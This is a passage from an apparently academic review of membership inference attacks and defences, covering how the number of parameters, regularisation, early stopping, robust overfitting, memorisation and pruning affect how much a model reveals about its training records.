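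Hsu and colleagues distinguish this leakage from membership inference. If K of n records change, every model in the old collection still belongs to the new one once the tolerance for "almost as good" grows by 2K/n. They infer that releasing a collection reveals little about whether any one record was in a large dataset. This argument is intuitive and does not prove differential privacy. It is weaker for their own dataset of 100 records, where changing one record already raises the tolerance by two percentage points. They also note that an attacker who can reconstruct training records can answer membership questions as a special case. Reconstructing records from a single image network, known as model inversion, is a separate problem, though *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) counts the membership experiments of 2019 and 2020 among the precedents for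 its own work on inversion.

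## A proof that more parameters reveal more about who was in the training data

Wider networks leaked more in the 2019 sweep, but widening a network also changes how it trains, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of parameters. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, avoided this problem by studying linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly. They proved that once a regression has well over twice as many parameters as training records, each additional parameter makes it easier to tell who was in the training data.

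### The regression and the attacker

Each record has D features, which are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and a label y, which is a number instead of a class:

y = x · β + noise.

Here x is the list of features and β is the list of true coefficients. Each coefficient is random with variance 1/D, so x · β has a variance of about 1 whatever D is. The noise has variance σ². The regression trains on n records and fits one coefficient to each of the first p of the D features, so it has p parameters.

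When p is larger than n, infinitely many lists of coefficients reproduce every training label exactly, including the noise. Minimum-norm regression picks the list with the smallest sum of squares.

The attacker has the features of one record and the model's output for it. They also know n, the training method and the distribution of the data, but not the record's label or the fitted coefficients. The theorem concerns attackers without the label because the model reproduces its training labels exactly at every p above n, so an attacker with the label could compare it with the output and have a membership advantage of 1. For example, an attacker without the label might want to know whether a clinic measured a patient's blood glucose on a certain day, without knowing the reading. This attacker is weaker than the ones in the previous section's attacks on image classifiers, who are assumed to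 know the label.

The attacker cannot infer membership from the features alone, because members and non-members come from the same population, so the evidence has to come from the output. For a given x, the output has one distribution over models trained on x and another over models trained without it. An attack amounts to a list of output values that count as "member". Each value on the list adds its probability under the first distribution to the true positive rate and its probability under the second to the false positive rate. The advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so the best list contains exactly those values that are more probable under the first distribution.

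This is a likelihood-ratio test, like LiRA, except that Tan and colleagues could calculate the two distributions instead of estimating them from reference models.

### The two variances

The theorem holds for n + 1 < p ≤ D, in the limit where n, p and D all grow and p/n stays fixed. Both distributions are then bell curves centred on zero, and only their variances differ:

variance on training points = σ² + ‖x‖²/D

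variance on new points = (n/p) · [ 1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D) / (p − n − 1) ] · ‖x_p‖²

Here x_p is the list of the first p features, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list.

The first formula doesn't contain p, the number of parameters, because the model's output on a training point is that point's own label and so varies exactly as much as labels do.

The second is easier to read for a record of typical length, for which ‖x‖² is about D and ‖x_p‖² about p. It then becomes

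n/D + n · (1 + σ² − p/D) / (p − n − 1).

The term n/D is the part of the true signal that the model has learned. The fitted coefficients can only be a combination of the n training inputs, and a new point has n/p of its squared length in the directions those inputs span. The other term comes from noise in the training labels and from the D − p features that the model ignores, which act as more noise. It shrinks as p grows because the model spreads the influence of each label over more features. These small contributions add up to the full label on that label's own training point, but on a new point they have random signs and mostly cancel.

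If training points have the larger variance, the best attack guesses "member" whenever the output is further from zero than a threshold t, where

t² = v_new · v_train · ln(v_train / v_new) / (v_train − v_new),

and v_new and v_train are the two variances. The advantage is the average over x of

2 · [ Φ(t/√v_new) − Φ(t/√v_train) ],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

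### An example with 400 records

Tan and colleagues simulated the case n = 400, D = 20,000 and σ² = 1 with 20,000 regressions at each of several values of p, and the outputs followed the predicted bell curves. The advantage at p = 4,000 takes four steps to compute:

1. On training points the variance is 1 + 1 = 2.
2. On new points it is 400/20,000 + 400 × (2 − 0.2)/3,599 = 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22.
3. The threshold is t² = 0.22 × 2 × ln(2/0.22) / (2 − 0.22) = 0.546, so t = 0.739.
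4. The advantage is 2 × [Φ(0.739/0.469) − Φ(0.739/1.414)] = 2 × (0.942 − 0.699) = 0.49.

The model's output is above 0.739 or below −0.739 for 60% of members and 11.5% of non-members. The same formulas give the other rows of this table. The last column is the model's average squared error on new records.

| Parameters p | Variance on new points | Membership advantage | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Squared error |
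|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 20.31 | 0.51 | 0.3% | 22.27 |
| 800 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 3.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 28% | 2.18 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 64% | 2.00 |

The advantage vanishes near p = 2n because the variances on training points and new points are equal there. If D is much larger than p, the variance on new points is about (1 + σ²) · n/(p − n), which equals the training variance of 1 + σ² when p = 2n. The two bell curves then coincide, so the output gives no evidence of whether a point was in the training data. In this example, the variances are equal at exactly p = 797.

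With fewer parameters than that, the variance is larger on new points than on training points. A model with barely more parameters than records needs huge coefficients to fit every label, so its outputs on new points vary widely. The attacker can therefore reverse the rule and guess "member" when the output is close to zero. Between n and 2n, extra parameters *reduce* leakage. Tan and colleagues considered this range less interesting because such models have large errors and are rarely used.

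The error column gives a more serious reason to doubt the example. The labels have a variance of 2, so a model that always predicted zero would have a squared error of 2.00, and the regression with all 20,000 parameters does no better. It has memorised the 400 training labels and predicts nearly zero for everyone else, which is why members are so easy to spot.

A regression that learns something useful leaks less. With almost no noise, n = 10,000 and p = D = 20,000, the formulas give a squared error of 0.5, half the error of always predicting zero. The predictions have variance 1 on training points and 0.5 on new ones, so the attacker's advantage is only 0.17. The theorem still holds, but the largest advantages it gives are for models that nobody would deploy.

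### Other data

Tan and colleagues also measured the advantage on three kinds of data that the theorem doesn't cover:

- **Hidden features.** The label depends on 20 features that the model never sees. It gets p noisy mixtures of them instead, for 200 records.
- **Time series.** A signal is a random sum of 1,024 cosine waves, and the model fits p of them to 128 measurements without noise. The attacker wants to know whether somebody took a measurement at a particular time, as in the blood glucose example.
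- **Random ReLU features.** A layer of p random neurons transforms the inputs, and a regression then fits one coefficient to each neuron, for 100 records with 5,000 inputs each.

For each kind of data, they picked one record, trained many models with it and many without it, and used histograms of the outputs in place of the calculated bell curves. They repeated this for 20 records. For all three kinds of data, the advantage rose with p once p was well above n. The time series had no label noise, so this kind of leakage doesn't depend on the model memorising errors in the data.

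The random-feature model comes closest to a neural network, but its neurons keep their random starting weights and only the last layer learns. Tan and colleagues hypothesized that the result extends to deep networks. They reasoned that any model that fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well has to treat training points and new points differently, since it reproduces the noise on the training points and suppresses it on the new ones.

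### Ridge regularisation can help the attacker

Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ on the size of the coefficients, so the model no longer fits every label exactly. Engineers use such penalties to reduce overfitting, and researchers had proposed them as a defence against membership inference. But Tan and colleagues found that in regressions with many more parameters than records, a stronger penalty increases the attacker's advantage.

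The reason lies in a simple identity. In ridge regression, the output on a training point is

(1 − s) × (output of a model trained without the point) + s × (the point's label),

where s lies between 0 and 1. Without a penalty s is 1, and it falls as the penalty grows. The penalty therefore weakens the trace of the label. It also shrinks the outputs on new points, often by a larger factor, and the attacker only cares about the ratio between the two variances.

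At p = 800 in the example above, the unpenalised regression leaks nothing. A penalty of nλ = 800 lowers s to 0.44. The variance falls from 2 to 0.46 on training points and from 1.99 to 0.21 on new ones, so the curves no longer coincide and the advantage rises from 0 to 0.18. The squared error drops from 3.94 to 2.20, so the penalty improves accuracy but worsens privacy. At p = 4,000, where the regression already leaks a lot, a penalty of nλ = 4,000 raises the advantage only from 0.49 to 0.51.

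This result depends on the attacker not having the label. Without the ridge penalty, an attacker who has the label has an advantage of 1. The penalty can only lower that advantage, because the model's outputs no longer match the training labels exactly. The same penalty can therefore make members easier to identify for an attacker without the label and harder to identify for one who has it.

Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion for classifiers in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*. They studied logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, with a ridge penalty, and assumed an attacker who knows the label. In their data, a few features carry all the signal, and a large number of weak, irrelevant ones can absorb label noise without spoiling predictions on new records, so extra parameters improve accuracy.

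They proved a counterpart of the identity above. If v is the output that the model would give without the record, then its output with the record in the training set is the number w that minimises

γ · loss(y, w) + ½ (w − v)².

Training pulls the output from v towards the label, and γ sets how strongly. With a fixed penalty, adding parameters improved accuracy and increased leakage, as in the linear theorem. But when the penalty grew with the model, a larger model could be more private than a smaller one of the same accuracy. The same pattern appeared in neural networks with early stopping in place of the ridge penalty.

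### Dropping parameters or adding noise

The linear theorem suggests an obvious defence, which is to use fewer parameters. Another is to add random noise to the model's outputs. Tan and colleagues showed that the two defences offer the same trade between privacy and accuracy. The model's squared error on new points is

1 + σ² + v_new − 2n/D,

so for given data it depends on the model only through v_new. The advantage also depends only on v_new, since the variance on training points never changes. Dropping features raises v_new, and so does adding noise to the outputs on new points.

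In the example, cutting the regression from 20,000 parameters to 4,000 raises v_new from 0.04 to 0.22. Keeping all 20,000 and adding noise with a variance of 0.18 has the same effect. Either way, the advantage falls from 0.73 to 0.49 and the squared error rises from 2.00 to 2.18.

The noise defence in the proof adds noise only to the answers for people who are not in the training set, so the model's owner would have to look up every query in the training data first. Adding noise to every answer is more usual, but it raises both variances and works less well. At a squared error of 3.94, cutting the model to 800 parameters removes the leakage altogether, while adding noise to all the answers of the full model leaves the attacker an advantage of 0.16. In this setting, dropping parameters is the better defence for an owner who can't treat members and non-members differently.

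### Averages and individual records

Membership advantage is an average, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any single person. It also gives little information about who is most at risk. A record enters the formulas only through its length, and with 20,000 independent features nearly all records have almost the same length, whereas real data contain outliers.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out the risk for one fixed record when everything else in the training set is random. They used Gaussian linear regression with fewer parameters than records, a range that the theorem of Tan and colleagues leaves out. To first order, leaving the record out of the training set raises the model's squared error on it by

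2 · e² · h / (n − p).

Here e is the difference between the record's label and the prediction from the true coefficients. The record's leverage, h, is the squared distance of its features from the centre of the data, measured in units of the data's spread. The gap is largest for records that are both unusual and hard to predict. For the same e, a record with ten times the leverage has a gap ten times as large.

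The average leverage is p, so when p is small compared with n, the gap for a typical record is about 2σ²p/n, which again grows with the number of parameters. But a record's own position and label can matter far more than the size of the model. Dorseuil and colleagues turned the formula into a score for deep networks by applying it to the last layer, which is linear. Computing the score requires only the one trained network, and it identified the most exposed records better than the training loss did.

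### Two-layer networks, where width drops out

The margin attack in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, to which width made no difference, seems to contradict the linear theorem. Its guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that have settled on a solution of a maximum-margin problem, and the records must be nearly at right angles to one another. With high probability, every training point then lies on the margin, while a new point gets an output of at most the order of

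margin × n × (largest overlap between two records) / (smallest squared length of a record),

where the overlap of two records is the sum of the products of their features. An attacker who can query the network and roughly knows the margin can therefore separate members from everybody else. As in the linear case, they look for outputs far from zero and don't need the label.

The width of the hidden layer doesn't appear in the limit. At the end of training, the network's output on x is a weighted sum of the overlaps between x and the training points. The weights in this sum combine the contributions of all the neurons, and the conditions that define the solution keep these weights balanced however many neurons there are. A separate result shows that when the data has a single feature, an attacker who knows all the network's weights can, under some further conditions, build a list of candidates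 of which at least a quarter are real training points. This share doesn't depend on the width or the number of records.

The two theorems conflict less than they seem to, because "more parameters" means different things in them. A linear regression has one parameter per input feature, so Tan and colleagues could add parameters only by giving the model more features of each record. Widening a hidden layer adds parameters without changing the input. In both settings, new points look different from training points because the number of input features is large relative to the number of records. The outputs on new points shrink roughly as √(n/p) in the regression, once p is large and D larger still, and are at most about n/√d in the two-layer network, where d is the number of inputs.

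The random-feature experiment is the exception, because p counts neurons there and the advantage still rose with p. Those models started with about as many neurons as records, and at that size each extra neuron changes the fit a lot. With the inputs fixed, a regression on more and more random neurons approaches a limiting model, so the effect of width should level off.

Neither theorem covers a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The two-layer result needs the number of inputs to be well above n². With 50,000 training pictures, n² is 2.5 billion, but each picture has only 3,072 inputs. The condition may be stricter than necessary. With 20 training points and 10,000 neurons, the theory requires more than about 400 inputs, but in experiments nearly all new points fell below the margin at 100 inputs, and about 80% did at 20. These networks also classified at least 85% of new points correctly,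 so unlike the regression with 20,000 parameters, they had learned something useful. *ImpMIA* (2025) turns the same maximum-margin conditions into a practical attack, which searches a pool of candidates for the records that best explain the network's final weights. Earlier attacks based on these conditions tried to reconstruct the training data and only worked on training sets of up to a few thousand examples.

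## Wider networks stopped early: more accurate and less leaky at once

The linear regressions that leaked more with every added parameter fitted their training labels exactly. A neural network approaches an exact fit gradually, over many passes through its training data (epochs), so whoever trains it can stop earlier. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality*, Tan and colleagues showed that a larger logistic regression model with a stronger penalty can be more private than a smaller one. They then made the same comparison for neural networks, using early stopping instead of the penalty.

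### Comparing widths at equal leakage

They varied the width w of three kinds of network:

- An 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with w, 2w, 4w and 8w channels in its four groups of blocks (w = 64 is the standard size). Each network trained on a random 25,000 pictures for about 256 epochs.
- A two-layer network for Purchase100, a dataset of 197,324 shoppers in 100 classes of shopping style. Each shopper has 600 yes-or-no entries for products bought. Each network trained on 10,000 shoppers for up to 3,000 epochs.
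- A Transformer, the design behind most language models, for translating English sentences into German. Each network trained on 14,500 of the 29,001 sentence pairs in a dataset called Multi30K, for 300 epochs.

The attacker knew the correct label and guessed "member" when the model's loss on an example was below a threshold. For pictures and sentences, each example had its own threshold. To set it, Tan and colleagues trained reference models on random subsets of the data, 50 for pictures and 15 for sentences, and picked the loss that best separated the models trained on that example from the rest. For the shopper data, they used one threshold for all examples.

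When every network stopped training at the epoch with the lowest validation error, wider networks generally made fewer mistakes and leaked more. This familiar trade-off appeared in all three tasks.

But validation error and leakage change at different speeds during training. Tan and colleagues therefore saved each network at regular intervals and stopped each width when its membership advantage was closest to a chosen value. At equal leakage, the wider networks had lower test error and had trained for fewer epochs. When all widths were stopped at the same test error instead, the wider networks leaked less.

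The pattern held in all three tasks, and also when the attacker used a single threshold for all pictures or sentences. It appeared only where the error was reasonably low, so a wider network doesn't help when a poor classifier is good enough.

The experiment is less reassuring about individual records. Tan and colleagues also measured the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and wider networks still leaked less. But the attack used the single loss threshold, which does badly at low false positive rates, so the result doesn't show how well wider networks would resist LiRA.

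The stopping rule is also hard to apply. Choosing when to stop by validation error alone leaves the wide network leakier than the narrower one. Stopping at a chosen level of leakage requires dozens of reference models to measure it. Tan and colleagues don't recommend early stopping as the only defence.

### Why leakage grows after the error settles

Test error counts wrong labels, while the loss also depends on confidence. Suppose that early in training a network gives the correct label of a typical picture a probability of 0.9, a loss of 0.105, whether or not the picture was in the training set. Later the probability might be 0.999 for training pictures and 0.95 for new ones, with losses of 0.001 and 0.051. The network labelled every picture correctly both times, so its error hasn't changed, but a loss threshold of 0.01 now separates the two groups.

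Tan and colleagues saw this in 20 residual networks of standard width. As training went on, losses generally fell for both training and new pictures, but faster for the training ones. The membership advantage kept rising after the test error had levelled off.

Hayes had given a theoretical reason to watch the loss gap, which is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. If training produces each possible network with a probability proportional to e^(−total training loss), the best attacker's evidence that a record is a member is proportional to

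τ − loss on the record,

where τ measures how hard the record is for networks that didn't train on it. If τ is the same for every record, the average difference in this evidence between members and non-members is exactly the loss gap. In his simulations with two bell-shaped classes, the gap stayed above zero even when the test error was zero. The weak point is the constant τ. LiRA gains much of its power from judging each picture against its own history, so the loss gap describes average leakage better than it describes the exposure of unusual records. *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022), which estimates causal effects instead of correlations, also identifies the loss gap as a significant cause of success for threshold attacks.

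A wide network memorises individual examples sooner than a narrow one, but width seems to speed up learning the general pattern even more, so for a while the wide network is more accurate for the same amount of memorisation. Tan and colleagues offered this as a description of their curves and did not explain what causes it.

### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

Tan and colleagues also proved that width harms privacy if regularisation doesn't increase with it. Their theorem covers logistic regression with p parameters, trained on n records with a ridge penalty of fixed strength λ. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. Under mild conditions on the features, the membership advantage tends to 1 as p/n tends to infinity, for any threshold and any λ.

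The proof turns on γ, the strength with which training pulls a record's output towards its label. If every feature has the same variance, in suitable units,

γ > (p/n − 1)/λ,

so the pull grows with the number of parameters. On new records the outputs shrink towards zero, which means a probability of 50% for either class.

With λ = 1 and 100 parameters per record, γ is at least 99. A training record whose output would otherwise be 0 then has an output w that satisfies w = 99/(1 + e^w), so w is about 3.35. The network gives the correct label a 97% probability, and the loss is 0.03, compared with 0.69 for a new record with output 0. A loss threshold of 0.2 would separate training records from new ones almost perfectly.

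The theorem is compatible with the neural network results because it holds λ fixed. As p grows, a fixed penalty becomes too weak to counteract the pull. If λ grows in proportion to p, the lower limit on γ does not change. In the equal-leakage comparison, the wide networks trained for fewer epochs, which acted like a growing penalty. Training every width for the same number of epochs is closer to fixing λ, and the wider networks then leak more.

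Leakage can grow even as accuracy improves. In Tan and colleagues' data with a few informative features and many weak ones, adding weak features lowers the test error if the penalty is very strong, but at any fixed penalty the attacker's advantage still tends to 1.

### How well early stopping protects one network

Song and Mittal proposed early stopping as a baseline in 2020, arguing that any defence that reduces accuracy should be compared with an undefended network trained for fewer epochs. Later measurements differ on how hard this baseline is to beat, and they don't compare widths.

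*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that early stopping can effectively reduce a network's vulnerability to membership inference, measured at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Distorting the training images cut the attack's success by up to a hundredfold. But *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) calls the protection from early stopping weak. In that experiment, the network still had a membership advantage of 19.13% after stopping early. However, it had reached 99.97% accuracy on its training data, so it had stopped too late to avoid fitting individual records. Its test accuracy was 87.93%, slightly better than without early stopping.

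Stopping much sooner does protect the records, but it lowers accuracy. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) compares early stopping with HAMP, a defence that makes a network's predictions less confident. On Purchase100, a network stopped after 15 epochs gave the attacker a true positive rate of 0.67%, close to HAMP's 0.4%, but was much less accurate. When the two methods allowed similar true positive rates, HAMP was on average 12.5% more accurate. Early stopping is therefore not the best defence for a network of a given size, and the gain from width in Tan and colleagues' experiments may partly reflect a mediocre baseline.

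### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, stopping early enough to protect privacy usually lowers accuracy somewhat. But in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new pictures gets worse if training goes on too long. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter named this effect robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

They trained a WRN-28-10 on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures for 200 epochs. At epoch 100 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, to a tenth. Robust accuracy on the test set jumped to 56.8%, its best value, and then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the network kept improving on its attacked training pictures. The same thing happened on other datasets and with TRADES, as this table of accuracies in per cent shows:

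| Training | Robust, best epoch | Robust, end | Natural, best robust epoch | Natural, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.0 | 49.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The attack limit was 4/255 on ImageNet, where results varied a lot from epoch to epoch, and 8/255 on the other datasets. On the smaller datasets, stopping at the best epoch slightly lowers natural accuracy, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also notes.

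These figures come from the epoch that did best on the test set, which inflates them slightly. For an 18-layer network, Rice and colleagues also used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. Robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the best test-set epoch, so stopping without the test set lowers accuracy very little.

Widening a network doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer networks at widths up to 20, and at every width robust accuracy was much higher at the best epoch than at the last. At width 20, it fell from 58.2% at the best epoch to 51.2% at the last. Both figures are higher than the corresponding ones at width 10, so the wider network was more robust even after overfitting.

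The learning rate mainly determined when overfitting began. With smoother schedules, performance still declined, though more gradually, and was worse at its best epoch. Network size also had some influence. On the shorter schedule used in the TRADES paper, an 18-layer network showed no decline by the end of training, while a wide residual network did. Rice and colleagues attributed this to both the smaller network's limited capacity and the short schedule, but it is only one comparison.

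Capacity alone doesn't decide whether a network overfits in this way. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that deep networks can fit attacked training pictures even when all the labels are random, though some adversarial training methods fail to do this. They identified this memorisation as a cause of robust overfitting. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes networks that fitted CIFAR-10 robustly even though their Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1. These networks needed 3,000 epochs without image distortions, and their robust accuracy was much worse on new pictures.

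### Does stopping early also reduce leakage from robust networks?

*Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) attributes the greater leakage of adversarially trained networks to robust overfitting, citing Rice and colleagues. But Rice and colleagues measured only accuracy and ran no membership attack.

Rice and colleagues' results show that stopping early weakens one simple attack, in which the attacker guesses "member" whenever the network still labels the altered picture correctly. This attacker's advantage equals the robust generalisation gap. At every width they tried, the best epoch had lower robust accuracy than the last epoch on training pictures and, by definition, higher robust accuracy on test pictures, so the gap was smaller. The higher test accuracy alone lowers the attacker's advantage by 8.2 points at width 10 and 7.0 points at width 20, and the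 lower training accuracy reduces it further. In the 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold was only slightly more accurate than this attack, so stopping early probably weakens stronger attacks too.

The best direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues' tests of a different remedy, weight perturbation. It reduced leakage on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN but raised robust accuracy only on CIFAR-10.

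It is still unknown whether width helps robust networks at equal leakage. No published experiment appears to have repeated Tan and colleagues' comparison on adversarially trained networks, whether with early stopping, weights averaged over the last stretch of training, or extra data. The wide network is more robust at its best epoch, but by then it may also fit its attacked training images more closely.

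Any benefit would also be limited to membership inference. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that leakage through attacks that reconstruct training pictures closely follows robustness itself, so making a network more robust could make those attacks easier.

Extra data removes most of the overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compares training with and without 20 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. Without them, the best network came at about epoch 86 of 400. With them, the best network came at the end of training, and stopping early made little difference. Rice and colleagues found no severe overfitting with 500,000 additional real photographs, but robust accuracy swung by almost ten points between epochs, so they still had to pick a good epoch. Doing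 so gave 59.8% robust accuracy. Of the remedies they tried, this was the only one that clearly improved on early stopping alone.

A smaller gap between training and test accuracy should help privacy, but it doesn't show that the original pictures are safe. The record WRN-94-16 trained mostly on generated pictures, but at its mixing ratio it must have used each of the 50,000 real ones more than a thousand times. The generators were also trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, so a generated picture can pass traces of a real one to a network that never trained on the original.

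## Which examples small and large networks memorise, and what pruning does

Tan and colleagues compared narrow and wide networks at equal average leakage, but two networks with the same average can still expose different people. Memorisation scores help to identify those people, because researchers can track each example's score from a small network to a large one.

### Memorisation scores from 8 to 110 layers

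In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) measured memorisation in residual networks with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100. At each size they trained 400 networks, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. About 280 networks therefore saw any given picture in training and about 120 did not, and comparing the two groups gives the picture's memorisation score.

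Averaged over all pictures, this score is just the gap between accuracy on pictures a network trained on and accuracy on pictures it didn't. The average rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. The accuracies that Lukasik and colleagues list for CIFAR-100 show why:

| Layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| 14 | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| 20 | 90% | 67% | 23 |
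| 32 | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| 56 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| 110 | 100% | 73% | 27 |

At first, extra layers mainly help the network fit its training pictures. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, only test accuracy can still rise, so the gap between the two narrows. The gap in the table peaks later than the average score did, perhaps because the networks in the memorisation experiment had fewer pictures to fit.

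The average memorisation score falls with size only if the networks are large enough to fit all their training data. On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues trained five sizes of MobileNet, a compact design for phones. None reached 100% training accuracy, and the average score rose with size. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) likewise reports that encoders (networks that learn to describe pictures without labels) memorise more when they have more parameters.

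The average also doesn't show that most scores lie near 0 or near 1, or that both groups grew as the networks got deeper. Both groups also grew when Lukasik and colleagues widened a 32-layer network in steps from width 1 to width 128. A larger network correctly labels more pictures without having trained on them, but the number it gets right only if it trained on them also rises.

They then sorted the CIFAR-100 pictures by how the score changed with depth, ignoring changes smaller than a threshold:

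| Threshold | No change | Increasing | Decreasing | Rising, then falling | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.3% | 17.5% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.10 | 39.5% | 29.8% | 10.5% | 18.7% | 1.6% |

The lower row is more trustworthy, because chance alone can produce a change of 0.05. Only 120 networks were available to estimate how often a picture gets its label from a network that wasn't trained on it, so the standard error can be as large as 0.046. Neither row fits the abstract's claim that most examples become less memorised as networks grow. Pictures whose score fell make up 46% of the upper row and 29% of the lower one, even including those whose score rose first.

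### Typical, hard and mislabelled pictures

Lukasik and colleagues also list predictions for individual pictures that 20-layer networks could already fit. The figures appear to come from networks that had not trained on the picture, since the others would nearly always give its label. The score is then about 1 minus the probability of the dataset's label. These pictures are extreme cases, chosen because their scores changed least or most:

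| Label in the dataset | Probability of that label, 20 layers | Probability of that label, 110 layers | Approximate score, 20 layers | Approximate score, 110 layers | Likeliest answer, 110 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Orange |
| Lion | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 | Lion |
| Plain | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.14 | Plain |
| Willow tree | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | Forest |
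| Telephone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | Television |

The orange is a typical picture, so a network of any size can identify it after training on the other oranges. The lion is hard to classify but correctly labelled. A 20-layer network usually has to train on that photograph to get it right, while a 110-layer network learns enough from other lions.

The picture shows a willow tree in a forest, so "willow tree" and "forest" both fit. The larger network tends to predict "forest", and gives the dataset's label, "willow tree", only if it trained on the picture. The same happens with mislabelled pictures. The better a network recognises what a picture shows, the less likely it is to give the wrong label unless it trained on the picture with that label.

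A small network protects mislabelled pictures because it can't fit them. The 8-layer networks got a third of their training pictures wrong, and a picture that a network gets wrong whether or not it trained on it has a memorisation score of zero. Underfitting gave the same protection in the small and certified networks of the 2019 experiment, and here it appears in single pictures.

Lukasik and colleagues illustrate the opposite effect with points on a plane. One class forms a ring, and the other forms a larger ring around it plus a handful of outliers in the middle. They left out one outlier and trained two networks. The smaller network, with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons (roughly 40,000 parameters), learned separate small regions around the remaining outliers. The larger network, with four hidden layers of 500 neurons (roughly 750,000 parameters), learned one connected region that usually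 included the missing point. The point's memorisation score was therefore lower in the larger network.

In a similar test that included the outlier in training, the larger network also kept the right label more often when random noise was added to the point, though this doesn't measure robust accuracy.

Computing these scores takes 400 training runs for each network size. Substitutes that need less computation, such as the average confidence in the correct label over the course of training, correlate well with the scores. But Lukasik and colleagues found that they do not cluster near 0 and 1 as the scores do. An owner who relies on the substitutes could miss the pictures whose exposure grows with network size.

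### Why fitting rare examples can pay

Preventing networks from memorising examples might leave those examples less exposed, but Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that it would also reduce accuracy. Data such as photographs have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each very rare. Many of these kinds will appear only once in a training set, and a network can only get such a kind right by fitting that one example.

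Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 training pictures are each the only example of their kind, and that each of these kinds makes up 1 in 50,000 of all pictures. Together, these kinds make up 10% of new pictures. A network that doesn't fit the 5,000 training pictures will get most of that 10% wrong.

Some lone examples are mislabelled, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, notes that there is no statistical way to tell these from useful rare ones during training. Fitting both can still be the better policy. Fitting a mislabelled lone example of a rare kind does little harm, because the network would probably have mislabelled that kind anyway.

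The argument weakens when wrong labels are common, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. The theory does have experimental support. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found test pictures that a network gets right largely because it memorised particular training pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features may also help by letting a network combine them.

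Rare examples are also the most vulnerable to membership inference attacks. Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Practical Membership Privacy of Deep Learning*, attacked large image classifiers that had been fine-tuned on new datasets. The attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate fell as a power law as the number of examples per class grew. The most vulnerable individual images were those that still produced large gradients at the end of training.

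Distillation can remove some memorisation without this cost. It trains a small network on the probabilities that a large network gives for each picture, instead of on the dataset's labels alone. Lukasik and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on the outputs of a 110-layer one. This lowered the small network's training accuracy from 98% to 95% but raised its test accuracy from 69% to 73%. Of the pictures whose memorisation score fell, 97.2% were ones whose score increases with network size, which are often ambiguous or mislabelled. The small network therefore lost the memorisation that helps least. But Lukasik and colleagues did not run a membership attack, and the large network had trained on the same pictures, so its probabilities may contain information about them.

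### Pruning as a defence

Pruning shrinks an existing network by setting its least important weights to zero. Engineers use it to fit networks onto phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Against Membership Inference Attack* (2020) that pruning also protects the training data.

They start from the best possible attacker, whose gain is

−log 4 + 2 · JS(outputs for members, outputs for non-members).

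JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of outputs are identical and grows as they differ. They reasoned that pruning should reduce overfitting and so bring the distributions closer together. This step is an intuition, since their theorem shows only that a large enough random network contains a pruned one that can imitate any given smaller network, which concerns accuracy and not privacy.

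Their algorithm prunes during training. It tries a range of limits on the number of weights per layer, trains a neural network as an attacker against each result, and keeps the version on which the attacker gains least. The table gives test accuracy and the attacker's accuracy, both in per cent:

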